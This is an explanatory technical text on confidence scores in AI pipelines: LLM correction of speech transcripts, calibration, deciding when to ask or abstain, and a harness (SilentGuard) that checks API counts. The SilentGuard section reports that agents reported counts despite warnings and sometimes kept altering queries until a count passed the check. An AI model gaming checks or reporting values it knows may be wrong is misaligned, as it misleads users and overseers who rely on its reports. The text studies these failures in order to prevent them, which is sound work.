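The simplest use of confidence is to decide which sentences a correcting model receives. Naderi, Hermann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems*, tested this on audiobook recordings with three versions of Whisper. One of their filters sent a sentence for correction if any word had a confidence score below 0.7. The table shows word error rates on the clearer of two test sets.

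| Whisper version | Sentences sent for correction | Uncorrected | Corrected by GPT-3.5 | Corrected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 86.6% | 8.13% | 6.55% | 5.65% |
| Medium | 64.3% | 4.27% | 3.42% | 3.54% |
| Large V3 | 53.0% | 2.78% | 2.86% | 3.21% |

Correction improved the weaker recognisers' transcripts but made the strongest recogniser's slightly worse, even though the filter had withheld nearly half of that recogniser's sentences from correction. GPT-4, the more capable corrector, made those transcripts worse than GPT-3.5 did.

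Naderi and colleagues also tried sending the whole sentence with a list of its low-scoring words and an instruction to change only those. On development data from the Tiny version, this lowered the error rate from 8.51% to 7.55% at best, while correction without a list lowered it to 6.65%. One reason may be that errors often span several words. The Tiny version wrote "see her me" for "sear me", and a model allowed to change only "see" can't fix that.

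### Training a corrector on confidence scores

*Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) included each word's confidence score in the correcting model's training as well as its prompts. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 130,000 transcripts of speech from people with Parkinson's disease, each paired with the correct text. In one prompt, "how" has a score of 1.00, "many" 0.85 and "rafelles" 0.61, and the right correction is "how many refills".

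The speakers used to test the model weren't in its training data. The shared sentences are mostly ones that many participants read aloud, and the unshared speech is individual commands and spontaneous talk. TORGO is a separate collection of speech from people with dysarthria. The table gives word error rates.

| Test set | Uncorrected | Model trained without scores | The same model, on sentences with a low-scoring word only | Model trained with scores |
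|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sentences | 15.64% | 4.69% | 4.55% | 4.95% |
| Unshared speech | 9.94% | 10.56% | 9.87% | 9.48% |
| TORGO | 10.83% | 20.01% | 10.73% | 10.58% |

The study's main result is a 10% relative reduction in error rate on unshared speech, from 10.56% for a correcting model without confidence scores to 9.48% for one with them. Most of that gain came from avoiding harmful corrections. The model without scores made the transcripts worse, and the reduction is only 4.6% compared with leaving them uncorrected. The same is true on TORGO, where the reduction is 47% against the model without scores but only 2.3% against no correction.

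The scores did not improve results on the shared sentences. Other speakers had probably read many of the same sentences in the training data, in which case the model could restore them without the scores. The simple filter also performed nearly as well as the specially trained model on TORGO, with much less effort.

Part of the difficulty is that these scores aren't probabilities of being right. The study's basic formula is:

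confidence = 1 − entropy / ln(V)

Entropy measures how widely the recogniser spreads its probability over the V tokens in its vocabulary. The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when every token has an equal share. Suppose V is 1,000 and the recogniser gives "fifty" 0.75 and "fifteen" 0.25. The entropy is 0.56 and ln(1,000) is 6.9, so the score is 1 − 0.56/6.9, or 0.92. Reading that as a 92% chance that "fifty" is right would be a serious mistake, because the recogniser gives "fifty" a probability of only 0.75.

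The researchers therefore used a variant with adjustable sensitivity, and the results depended heavily on the setting. On TORGO, the error rate ranged from 10.58% to 12.56%, which is worse than no correction. With transcripts from a version of Whisper, it ranged from 8.51% to 15.40%, compared with 8.64% uncorrected. The reported results match a different setting for each test set, so error rates will probably improve less in a pipeline that has to fix one setting in advance.

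The scores also affected how often the model edited more than how well it edited. On unshared speech with below-average confidence, it improved 24.3% of utterances and harmed 12.0%. On such speech with above-average confidence, it improved 10.1% and harmed 5.0%, so the ratio of improvements to harms was about two to one in both cases. The study covers mainly mild to moderate Parkinson's disease, and the researchers warn that the results may not extend to severe cases.

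### Whether models use the scores they receive

*Tell Me How Sure You Are* (Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh, 2026) isolates the effect of confidence scores by giving language models the same evidence with and without them. In one test, published in November 2026, an image model picked ten descriptions for each of 80 photographs and scored how well each description fitted. A language model then had to name the kind of place from the descriptions, without seeing the photograph. The researchers also shuffled the scores among the descriptions, so that the same numbers were attached to the wrong items. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the four kinds of place.

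| Language model | No scores | Correct scores | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Shuffling the scores removed most of the gain, so the models were matching scores to items and not just becoming more careful. The descriptions in this test came in random order. In the main experiment, where they presumably came in order of score, the models did much better even without seeing the scores (0.61 to 0.86), which suggests that a ranking alone is useful.

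On skin lesions, where specialised classifiers supplied the evidence and the scores, the gains ranged from 0.25 to 9.1 points. Models that also received the image gained less. All the models were small, and each task involved choosing from a short list, which is simpler than correcting a transcript.

A score can also change the wording of an answer. In *When Derived Measurements Mislead* (2026), a language model received a heart-rhythm measurement from an optical pulse sensor, along with a reliability label and the probability that the measurement was unreliable. Code derived the label from the probability, so the two couldn't conflict. In one case, a "LOW" label and a probability of 0.9961 led the model to advise caution, while a "HIGH" label left its answer unchanged.

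Other models misread the score they were given. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested systems that identify cyberattacks from the reports of several tools, some of them corrupted. One system also gave the language model a trust score that compared the competing labels. The model adopted the corrupted label for 307 suspicious network connections, even though the trust score favoured the right label each time. In 88% of these cases, the model's explanation cited the check behind the score as support for the wrong label. A fixed rule that used the same score never adopted a corrupted label. The 307 cases are all failures, so they don't show how often the model misread the score overall.

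The other evidence is also mixed. Yang and colleagues found that reliability labels on search results only partly reduced models' reliance on false ones. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with an imperfect partner. Telling the models how reliable the partner was fixed some errors and caused new ones.

The results may differ because the scores were the model's only guide to which descriptions to trust in the photograph test. In the cyberattack test, the model also had several tool reports that agreed with each other, and this agreement may have outweighed the scores. Where a low score must have a consequence, ordinary code should therefore act on it, and the language model can also receive the score as additional information.

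### Why confidence does not multiply

Suppose each of three stages gets 95% of doses right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%. That number is the wrong confidence to attach to the final dose, for three reasons.

Stages share errors, which affects how often they are all correct. If the three stages each get 5% of doses wrong, all three are correct for 95% of doses when they fail on the same mumbled ones, and for 85% when their failures never coincide. Shared errors also make agreement misleading. In the cyberattack study, two tools with the same corruption agreed so consistently that a standard method for estimating reliability from agreement rated the corrupted side as almost certainly right.

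Two language models can make the same error because they have similar expectations. In the earlier example, sound and context together made "fifteen" 75% likely. If a second model treats that 75% as evidence from the sound alone and applies the 9:1 odds from context a second time, the odds for "fifteen" rise from 3:1 to 27:1, or 96%, even though nobody has listened to the recording again.

Later stages can also repair earlier errors, so the right calculation for a correcting model is:

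P(final right) = P(upstream right) × P(kept) + P(upstream wrong) × P(repaired)

Suppose the recogniser gets 90% of doses right, and the next model keeps 98% of the right ones and repairs 40% of the wrong ones. After the second stage, 92.2% of doses are right (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.40). Multiplying the stages' confidence scores can't produce this increase, because the product of numbers below one is smaller than each of them. The repair and damage rates (40% and 2% here) have to come from an audit of the pipeline.

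Finally, the scores may be wrong. If items scored 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, three independent stages are all right 61% of the time, not the 86% that the scores imply. According to Xia and colleagues, nobody has established when combined scores from different kinds of components stay calibrated. For now, the practical answer is to check a sample of final values against the source and measure how often they are right.

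### One doubtful amount on a clean page

Averaging causes a different problem, because it can hide a low score on an important word. Suppose a recogniser reads a 200-word invoice and gives 199 of the words a score of 0.99 and the total due a score of 0.40. The page average is still 0.987, although the total is more likely wrong than right if the scores are calibrated.

The study of disordered speech shows the same effect in sentences. On the shared sentences, the error rate was 8.08% when the filter sent whole sentences for correction based on a low average score, and 4.55% when it checked for any single low-scoring word.

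Using the lowest score on a page doesn't fully solve the problem, because long pages nearly always contain a low-scoring word. If 2% of words score low at random, 98% of 200-word pages contain at least one. Naderi and colleagues' filter had this problem even with sentences, sending 53% to 94% of them for correction. It is better to give each important field, such as the total, the date or the account number, its own score, equal to the lowest word score in that field.

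### Confidence in the rewritten sentence

A correcting model can produce its own confidence score, but if it receives only text, that score estimates how likely its sentence is, given the transcript and the model's knowledge of language. The score cannot reflect how clearly a word was spoken, because a mumbled "fifty" and a clear one reach the model as the same text.

A wrong repair can even raise the score while moving the text further from the sound, because replacing a rare word with a common one makes a sentence more probable as language, whatever the speaker said. Kudryavtsev and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct its own drafts of synthetic Russian speech without the audio. The word error rate roughly doubled, from 2.4% to 5.1%, and the character error rate nearly quadrupled, from 0.7% to 2.6%, which suggests that the model replaced whole words instead of respelling them. The model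 also lost some of the technical terms.

A model's certainty also does not reliably follow the quality of its evidence. In the skin-lesion test, adding the classifiers' scores led Llama-3.1-8B to correct some of its wrong answers, but its uncertainty fell in only 48% of those cases.

Alves (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, also found that when a model is asked to score its own confidence, the scores can appear well calibrated and still be too coarse to separate good answers from bad. A model that gives every answer 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which answers to check. Alves got better results by training a small predictor on the model's internal state, though it transferred only modestly to new datasets. Such a predictor still can't detect a mismatch with a recording the model never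 received.

Naderi and colleagues suggest a more direct check, returning the corrected text to the recogniser to score the new words against the recording. For the prescription, this would show that "fifteen" matches the recording less well than "fifty". It wouldn't establish the correct dose, but it would keep evidence from the sound separate from evidence from context. A document pipeline could do the same with the page image.

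### How a score changes meaning on the way

A confidence value can pass between components unchanged and still come to mean something else. Xia and colleagues therefore describe uncertainty by recording the value along with what it is about, what decision it supports, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it.

Their example is an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether a contractor can have an exception for buying a laptop, and the policy documents barely mention contractors. At first, the model's low confidence is about its draft answer. The system then uses that confidence to decide whether to continue, and warns the employee that the policy coverage looks incomplete. The warning is now about whether there is enough information to decide. If many such cases are logged, managers may use them to judge whether the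 assistant should handle contractor questions at all.

These changes are reasonable as long as each component keeps track of them. Xia and colleagues name three failures that occur when components don't, and all three could happen to the dictated dose:

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the prescription pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | The number no longer means what it did | An entropy score of 0.92 becomes "92% likely to be right" |
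| Object drift | The number becomes attached to something else | The score for "fifty" stays in the confidence field after the word changes to "fifteen" |
| Role mismatch | A number made for one purpose serves a more demanding one | A score meant for sorting words by doubt decides whether an order goes through |

The framework comes from a survey of other research, so it doesn't show how common these failures are. It explains why better calibration wouldn't be enough, since a perfectly calibrated score for "fifty" is wrong when it appears next to "fifteen". Xia and colleagues also note that detailed signals are harder to pass between components than single numbers, which is a reason to agree on a format before building the stages.

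### A record for each span

The remedy is to give every doubtful or changed span its own record, which later stages can add to but not overwrite. It should contain:

- the place in the recording, page or tool result
- the original reading and its alternatives
- the upstream score, with the name of the component and the kind of score
- the replacement, if there is one
- the component that made the change, and the evidence it had

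A correction record leaves the original reading blank for an added word and the replacement blank for a deleted one. For an unreadable patch, it gives the location but no reading. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), a study of speech systems that ask about doubtful words, also recommends marking corrected spans, because a correcting model can insert words nobody said into documents such as meeting minutes.

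*From OCR to Analysis* (2026) describes a similar record for scanned historical texts, with a confidence value for each correction. The value can come from a model's score for the edit, the certainty of a rule or a human reviewer's approval. The study doesn't treat values from different sources as comparable, and uses them only to rank corrections within one pipeline. If a record contains only "0.9", a reader can't tell which kind of source the value came from.

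Ordinary code should fill in the record. It can find changes by comparing a model's input with its output, as the gate in EditVeto does. It should record the evidence by listing what the component received, such as text, candidate transcripts or audio. The model's explanation is a poor substitute. In the cyberattack study, models cited a check as evidence for the opposite label.

The records can stay outside the prompt, in a database linked to the text. The next model then needs only the few entries relevant to its task. A score is enough for words that are clear and unchanged.

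### One dose through three stages

In the prescription pipeline, a recogniser transcribes the order, a tidying model corrects it, and a third model writes the medication list. Suppose the recogniser's scores are calibrated and the tidying model now receives the candidate transcripts too. The record for the dose would grow like this:

| | Recogniser | Tidying model | List-writing model |
|---|---|---|---|
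| Place in the recording | 1.4 to 1.9 seconds | The same | The same |
| Original reading | fifty | fifty | fifty |
| Alternative | fifteen | fifteen | fifteen |
| Recogniser's scores | fifty 0.75, fifteen 0.25 | The same | The same |
| Current value | fifty | fifteen | 15 mg |
| Change at this stage | None | fifty to fifteen | Format only |
| Evidence at this stage | Sound | Candidate transcripts and context, no sound | Tidied text, no sound |

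The recogniser's score for "fifteen" stays at 0.25 after the tidying model's change. If the tidying model produces its own score, the record stores it separately as a judgment from context. Code can then detect that the final dose differs from the recogniser's first choice and that no component checked it against the audio.

The link is easiest to lose in the third stage, because the model condenses a day's notes and may reorder or merge them. Code has to match "15 mg" to the span it came from. If it finds no match, or finds two spans with different doses, it should record the origin as unknown instead of using the nearest span's score.

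The record also helps distinguish independent confirmation from repetition. Suppose the day's notes mention 15 mg a second time. An order that the doctor typed would be new evidence, but a summary of the same dictation would add nothing, because both mentions would come from the same half-second of sound.

When someone calls the doctor, the answer becomes another entry, with the person's name and the time. If the doctor says "fifty", the list changes back to 50 mg, and the record still shows that the recogniser was right and identifies the model that changed the dose.

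## Deciding when to accept, ask again or withhold

Once a pipeline has flagged a value as doubtful, it has five choices.

| Choice | When it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the value | An error is unlikely or easy to undo | Some errors get through |
| Re-run the stage | The fault is temporary | Time, and a repeated action if the call changed something |
| Seek independent evidence | The recording, a second reader or another database is available | Time and access |
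| Ask the user | The user knows the answer and is still there | The user's attention |
| Abstain | Nothing else settles the matter, and a wrong value is worse than none | The user gets no value |

Re-running a stage is the easiest response to automate, but it often repeats the error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested a harness that sends every tool call twice and keeps the second result. On ToolMaze tasks where only the first call to a tool went wrong, agents completed 60.4% of the tasks, compared with 39.9% without the repeat. On real web services that ignored part of the request every time, the repeat made almost no difference. It also duplicated bookings, payments and messages, about 2.4 times per ToolMaze run.

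### When a question is worth its cost

A pipeline should ask when

probability of error × cost of an undetected error > cost of asking

Suppose someone asks a smart speaker for a song, and there is a 25% chance that the recogniser got the title wrong. If the wrong song plays, the user will notice at once and take perhaps five seconds to correct it. Playing the song without asking therefore loses 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 seconds on average, while asking a question takes four seconds every time, so the speaker should just play the song. Asking would save time only if the chance of an error were above 80%.

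The doctor's prescription also has a 25% chance of error, and a phone call to check it takes five minutes of staff time. The call is worthwhile if an undetected error is worse than losing 20 minutes (5 / 0.25). A wrong dose is clearly worse than that, so we can apply the rule without measuring the harm exactly.

The same rule can lead to too many calls. If a hospital treats a wrong dose as equivalent to 5,000 lost minutes, a call is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.1%, which would cover nearly every dictated dose. The hospital then needs a quicker check, such as reading the order back while the doctor is still in the room.

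The rule assumes that an answer always fixes the error. If answers fix only half of the errors, because people mishear the reply or confirm without listening, the left side has to be halved. The probability also has to be calibrated, since an overconfident recogniser will trigger too few questions.

The same logic applies to abstaining, with the harm of having no value replacing the burden of asking. A missing song title does almost no harm, but a missing dose delays treatment, which may be safe for a painkiller at bedtime and dangerous in an emergency.

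### Costs measured in syllables

Designers of spoken dialogue systems worked on this problem long before large language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described an email assistant that estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in the middle, and acted when it was high. The two thresholds between these ranges depended on how much harm a wrong choice would do. If the assistant couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. A document pipeline could likewise return "March 2019" when the day is illegible.

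Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, set thresholds by estimating from recorded conversations how much harm errors did, rather than by hand. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, did the same for a system that gave walking directions in a virtual city. He measured the harm in syllables because the total number spoken predicted user satisfaction better than anything else in the data.

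The system could accept the words it recognized, ask the user to confirm them ("A red building?"), repeat them in passing ("Ok, a red building, can you see a tree?") or reject them. The thresholds below follow from Skantze's cost formulas and estimates.

| User's words | Extra syllables after a misunderstanding | Best action, by the probability that the system heard correctly |
|---|---|---|
| "I can see a mailbox" | 76 | Reject below 11%, ask up to 76%, mention in passing up to 83%, then accept |
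| "I can see a two storey building" | 11 | Reject below 71%, then accept |
| "I want to go to an ATM" | 262 | Reject below 47%, ask up to 96%, then accept |

A single threshold of, say, 80% would be wrong for the ATM, where a mistake sends the user to the wrong place. It would also be too strict for "the two-storey building", a phrase that gives the system little information about the user's location and for which asking again is never the best choice.

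Users failed to correct 82% of the errors that the system mentioned in passing, and they failed to confirm a third of the correct values it asked about. Skantze suggests that this was partly due to the system's intonation, because users often didn't recognise the short phrases as checks. The study covered 16 people and didn't test the calculated thresholds in a working system.

### Leaving the decision to a language model

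*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the cost rule to language models. For each possible question, the model estimates the likely answers and how much each would improve its final choice. It asks the best question only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of asking. A question whose answer couldn't change the choice has no value, however uncertain the model is.

In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was a confidence threshold, which had to be retuned for each task because it ignored the stakes.

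Models don't reliably make this calculation unprompted. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Agents using the paper's method, which estimates the value of each question, asked fewer questions when users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, as with the song.

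In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), participants rated how likely they would be to ask for clarification before following a request. Some possible mistakes were trivial, like opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and others were serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants were more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, but this mattered less than whether they were uncertain at all.

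How much a question burdens someone also depends on what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, so a question about one task takes time that another may need. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive. The agent completed less of the work than when it could consult a supervisor freely, but gained more from each question. A prompt can therefore make a model ask more selectively, but for a dose or a payment, a threshold in ordinary code is safer because it applies every time.

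### Asking about the part that went wrong

A system can ask about only the doubtful part of what the user said, instead of asking "What did you say?", which makes the user repeat everything. *Can You Give Me Another Word for Hyperbaric?* (Ayan, Mandal and colleagues, 2013) describes a speech translation system that asks such targeted questions, and *Modelling Human Clarification Strategies* (Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg, 2013) is about when people ask them.

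*Proactive for Uncertainty* applies the idea to current systems. It builds on work by Skantze and on Bohus's *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (2007). Its detectors tag each suspect word with a cause, and GPT-5.2 turns the tags into a question. If noise covered a word, the system asks the user to repeat it or move somewhere quieter. If the audio was clear but the word was unfamiliar to the recogniser, the system asks for a spelling or another term. It can ask up to three times.

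In one example, a speaker on a financial call mentioned "criticized and classified loan ratios" and "aggressive gradation". The recogniser transcribed these as "criticizing classified vulnerations" and "aggressive radiation". After three questions, the word error rate for the passage fell from 41% to 2.4%.

The researchers compared asking these questions with a single correction by GPT-5.2, which received the recogniser's best candidate transcripts but couldn't ask any. The table gives word error rates.

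| Speech | Uncorrected | One correction, no questions | Up to three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News read aloud | 4.23% | 3.78% | 3.77% |
| Indian-accented English | 6.08% | 5.84% | 4.72% |
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.57% | 17.08% | 12.12% |

The questions added nothing on clear speech and would only have annoyed the user. In noise, they reduced errors by 31%, compared with about 3% for correction alone. The researchers explain that the right words were often missing from every candidate transcript, so the model could not choose them.

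Better transcripts also led to better answers. On two sets of spoken instructions, a language model's answers scored 87 and 84 out of 100 when it received the correct text, but 75 and 69 when the speech was distorted. After the questions, both sets scored about 83.

GPT-5.2 played the user in place of real people, and a speech synthesiser read its replies in a clear voice. When the synthesiser copied the original speakers' Indian accents, the error rate after three questions rose from 4.72% to 5.15%, which removes about a third of the gain. Making the simulated user less cooperative didn't significantly change the quality of the answers.

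The system's main limit was detection, because when it flagged nothing in a faulty sentence, it asked nothing and the error stayed. On clean financial calls, the detectors found 58% of the wrong words, compared with 24% for a confidence score with the same rate of false alarms. Dropped words were harder to detect, and the detectors found between 20% and 63% of them, depending on the distortion. Naming the wrong cause did less damage than missing the error, because a question about noise still gave the user a chance to repeat the word. In noisy speech, sentences with the wrong cause improved about 60% as much as those with the right one.

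A system may also ask for clarification and then fail to use the answer. One simulated user said "We were dunzo" and spelled out D-U-N-Z-O when asked, but the system wrote "Zoe".

### Web services that ignore part of a request

Users usually can't answer questions about tool results, because they asked the agent to find out. So the harness has to test the result itself. Dip and colleagues first measured how often this is necessary.

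One study tested 15 public research APIs, which programs use to query services such as gene databases and literature indexes. The researchers sent each API a correct request with a filter, the same request without the filter, and versions with a plausible mistake in the filter's name. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success status. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, reported 2,921,148 matches, about 691 times the correct 4,225.

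Three APIs silently ignored a filter when its value contained a typo, such as a malformed date. Six of the 14 that the researchers could test returned fewer records per page than requested, without an error. In all, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent failure. An agent can easily misname a filter if the documentation is slightly wrong.

### The count check

SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues built, finds these failures by asking the same API more questions. Every record either meets a condition or doesn't, so the two groups must add up to the whole:

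matches with the condition + matches with its negation = matches without the condition

Suppose an agent wants to know how many tumour samples in a catalogue passed quality control. The true answer is 45.

| Query | Working API | API that ignores the quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour samples that passed | 45 | 120 |
| Tumour samples that did not pass | 75 | 120 |
| All tumour samples | 120 | 120 |
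| Result of the check | 45 + 75 = 120 | 120 + 120 ≠ 120 |

Taken alone, 120 is a believable answer. The two extra queries prove that the API didn't apply the filter, but they don't reveal the number 45. The harness repeats the test for every condition in the request, so a request with three conditions needs six extra queries.

If the check fails, the harness repeats the call once. If the check fails again, the harness removes the number from the reply and tells the agent not to guess. The harness then accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two other answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

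### Evidence, permission and enforcement

To find out which parts of this design matter, the researchers had seven open models count records in a synthetic catalogue of 400. The catalogue returned only totals, and in the faulty runs it made the same kind of error on every call. The judge in the table is another language model, gpt-oss-120b, which reviewed each result.

| Protection | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
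|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Judge advises, without the check's results | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| Judge can block, without the check's results | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Judge advises, with the check's results | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Judge can block, with the check's results | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Harness warns that the check failed | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Harness warns, and the agent may abstain | 18.2% | 83.5% |
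| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The judge was nearly useless without the extra queries, even when it could block an answer, because it had no evidence that the number was wrong. Similarly, the code-based monitor described earlier helped least when the data was incomplete but looked normal.

Evidence alone didn't change the answers much either. With the check's results, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agents still reported the flagged number in 77.4% of those. They hadn't simply missed the warnings. In a related test with an earlier version of the check, the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning.

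Many of the agents seem to have assumed they had to give a number. Among agents that received a warning, telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" cut the share of wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. The effect varied greatly by model, with one giving no wrong answers and another answering wrongly 59% of the time. When agents were given permission to abstain but no evidence, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

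Enforcement made the results much less dependent on the model. When the harness withheld failed values, no model gave more than 4% wrong answers. Hiding the values contributed to this. In a variant where the harness rejected unchecked answers but left the failed count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong on average, and 24.8% for the worst model. Agents often kept changing the query until another count passed, then reported it.

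### Results with GPT-5.6 and real services

The researchers also tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which are newer and stronger than most models studied in this field. The table shows wrong answers when the catalogue had a fault.

| Model | No protection | Warning, may abstain | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
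| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

A warning with permission to abstain was nearly enough for Sol, but not for the other two models. Telling the models to run the count check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5%, but it also reduced correct answers on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models abstained too often. With SilentGuard, they answered 98.1% of the fault-free tasks correctly.

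In a more realistic test, agents queried nine of the real APIs using documentation that had one filter name slightly wrong. For the seven open models, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% of runs to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. For GPT-5.6, it cut wrong answers from 57.8% to 8.9%.

The count check contributed little to this result. Most of the gain came from a much simpler test, which rejects a request if the filter's name isn't on the API's published list. Used alone, this test left 21.0% of answers wrong. The agent could often use the resulting error to find the right name and get the right count.

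The name test can't detect a valid filter with a badly written value. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a wildlife database, gave dates in the wrong format, all the answers were wrong with the name test alone. When SilentGuard also tried a different date to see whether the count changed, wrong answers fell to 20.0%, but only 2.9% were correct, and the agents abstained in the rest.

### Fewer answers and far fewer errors

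SilentGuard mostly prevents errors by abstaining. In the catalogue test, agents without protection happened to give the right count in 16.4% of the faulty runs. With SilentGuard this fell to 2.4%, and 95.8% of the answers were "cannot be determined".

Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how common faults are. Researchers measure it by coverage, the share of tasks that get an answer, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If a quarter of the tasks have a fault, agents without protection answer 90% of tasks with a risk of 24.6%, while agents with SilentGuard answer 67% with a risk of 3.3%. Out of 1,000 tasks, SilentGuard prevents about 200 wrong answers (20 instead of 220) and loses about 30 right ones (650 instead of 680).

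The cost of an error can settle the choice here too. Dip and colleagues score each method as correct answers minus λ times wrong answers, where λ is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one. For the faulty runs, withholding scores better than no protection when

λ > (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7) ≈ 0.2

Withholding a count is better than returning it if a wrong count does more than a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. For tasks that asked for a list of records, with faults the designers hadn't planned for, the harm had to be more than 1.9 times the good. Someone browsing a catalogue might therefore prefer an imperfect list to none, but someone choosing patients for a trial would not.

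In another experiment, the harness tried to repair the count by calculating it another way. On the faults this method was designed for, 57.3% of the answers were correct and 3.0% were wrong, which was far better coverage than withholding gave. The researchers then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 tasks through the harness without a model.

| Harness | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
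| No protection | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| Withholds failed counts | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Repairs failed counts | 79 | 102 | 35 |

Of the 102 wrong answers in the last row, 49 were repairs that the harness had marked as verified. A user would have had less reason to question these than an unmarked result. Repair is therefore reasonable only for faults where a separate check can confirm the new value.

### Faults that pass the check

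All 53 wrong answers from the withholding harness came from faults that the count check couldn't detect. The check tests whether an API's answers are consistent with each other, and an API can be consistently wrong. If it treats "lung" as matching "lungfish" in every query, the matches and non-matches still add up to the total. The check caught at most 2.8% of the false counts from an API built to adjust its answers to pass. Only a source outside the API could reveal errors that pass the check.

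The check also can't detect a condition the agent left out. In some of the real APIs, filters are part of a free-text search, and an agent that used plain words instead of a proper filter got a count that was self-consistent but answered a different question.

The check can also raise false alarms. Records with a blank quality field may count as neither passed nor not passed, so the sum can fail even though the API works. Totals can also change between two queries on a live database. The identity held in all 25 live queries the researchers tried, but that is a small sample.

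Many operations don't allow an exact check. Of 84 operations in 13 well-documented APIs, 23 didn't. Every search or list operation allowed one, but only 5 of the 16 operations that look up a single record did. A bank balance comes from a single-record lookup, so the harness would need a second source to check it.

Where no exact check exists, SilentGuard uses patterns from earlier correct replies, such as a price always being positive. These patterns can have exceptions, so when a value breaks one, the harness normally warns the agent and leaves the value in place. It withholds the value only if the estimated rate of false alarms is at most 1%. The estimate for a pattern that has held n times is 1 / (n + 2), so a pattern must hold at least 98 times without an exception to meet this limit. No pattern in the tests did.

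### Checks for transcripts and documents

The same distinction between proof and suspicion applies to speech and scanned pages, although SilentGuard's tests didn't cover them. Documents often contain numbers that must agree. Suppose an invoice lists items of 120.00, 45.50 and 19.50 and a total of 185.00. If the page-reading stage outputs 46.50 for the second item, the items add up to 186.00. The mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which number, and the sender may have made the mistake. The pipeline should therefore check the page image before it withholds anything.

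Code should run this test on the reader's raw output, because a correcting model might change an item to make the invoice add up, which would remove the evidence of a misreading.

Many identification codes include a check digit, calculated from the other digits. A 13-digit book number passes the check if its digits, multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, add up to a multiple of 10. For 9780306406157, the sum is 100. If a reader mistakes the 4 for a 9, the sum becomes 115 and the number fails. Any single wrong digit makes the number fail, though about one in ten random numbers would pass.

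A check digit is much better at detecting errors than at repairing them. If one digit of a 13-digit ISBN is smudged, exactly one value fits, and code can safely fill it in. But if the ISBN fails the check and nobody knows which digit is wrong, 13 different one-digit changes would make it pass. A model that picks one of them produces a valid ISBN that may belong to another book.

A second reader helps with text that has no such structure, like names. Suppose two readers each misread 2% of the amounts in a set of receipts. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.04% of the amounts, and they disagree on about 4%, which a person can check. But if they share half their errors, they agree on a wrong value for 1% of the amounts. Language models tend to share errors, so a traditional recogniser is a better second reader for a language model than another language model is.

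Speech allows fewer exact checks. A date can be checked against its weekday. If the speaker said "Tuesday the eighth of December 2026" and the recogniser wrote "eighteenth", the mistake can be detected because 18 December is a Friday. A phone number can be checked for the right number of digits. There is no similar check for a "not" or an unfamiliar surname, so the system has to rely on the recogniser's confidence, go back to the recording or ask the speaker.

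For the dictated prescription, the best check would be a second number in the same order. If the doctor had said "three milligrams per kilo" for a child of five kilos, only fifteen milligrams would fit. Without that second number, both fifteen and fifty are plausible, and a range check would accept either. Someone can replay the recording, but with odds of 3 to 1 between the two readings, it may still be unclear which one the doctor said. If so, the pipeline should ask the doctor and leave the dose blank until the doctor answers. If the patient can't wait, a clinician has to choose the dose, with both readings and the recording available.

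## Showing people which parts were guessed

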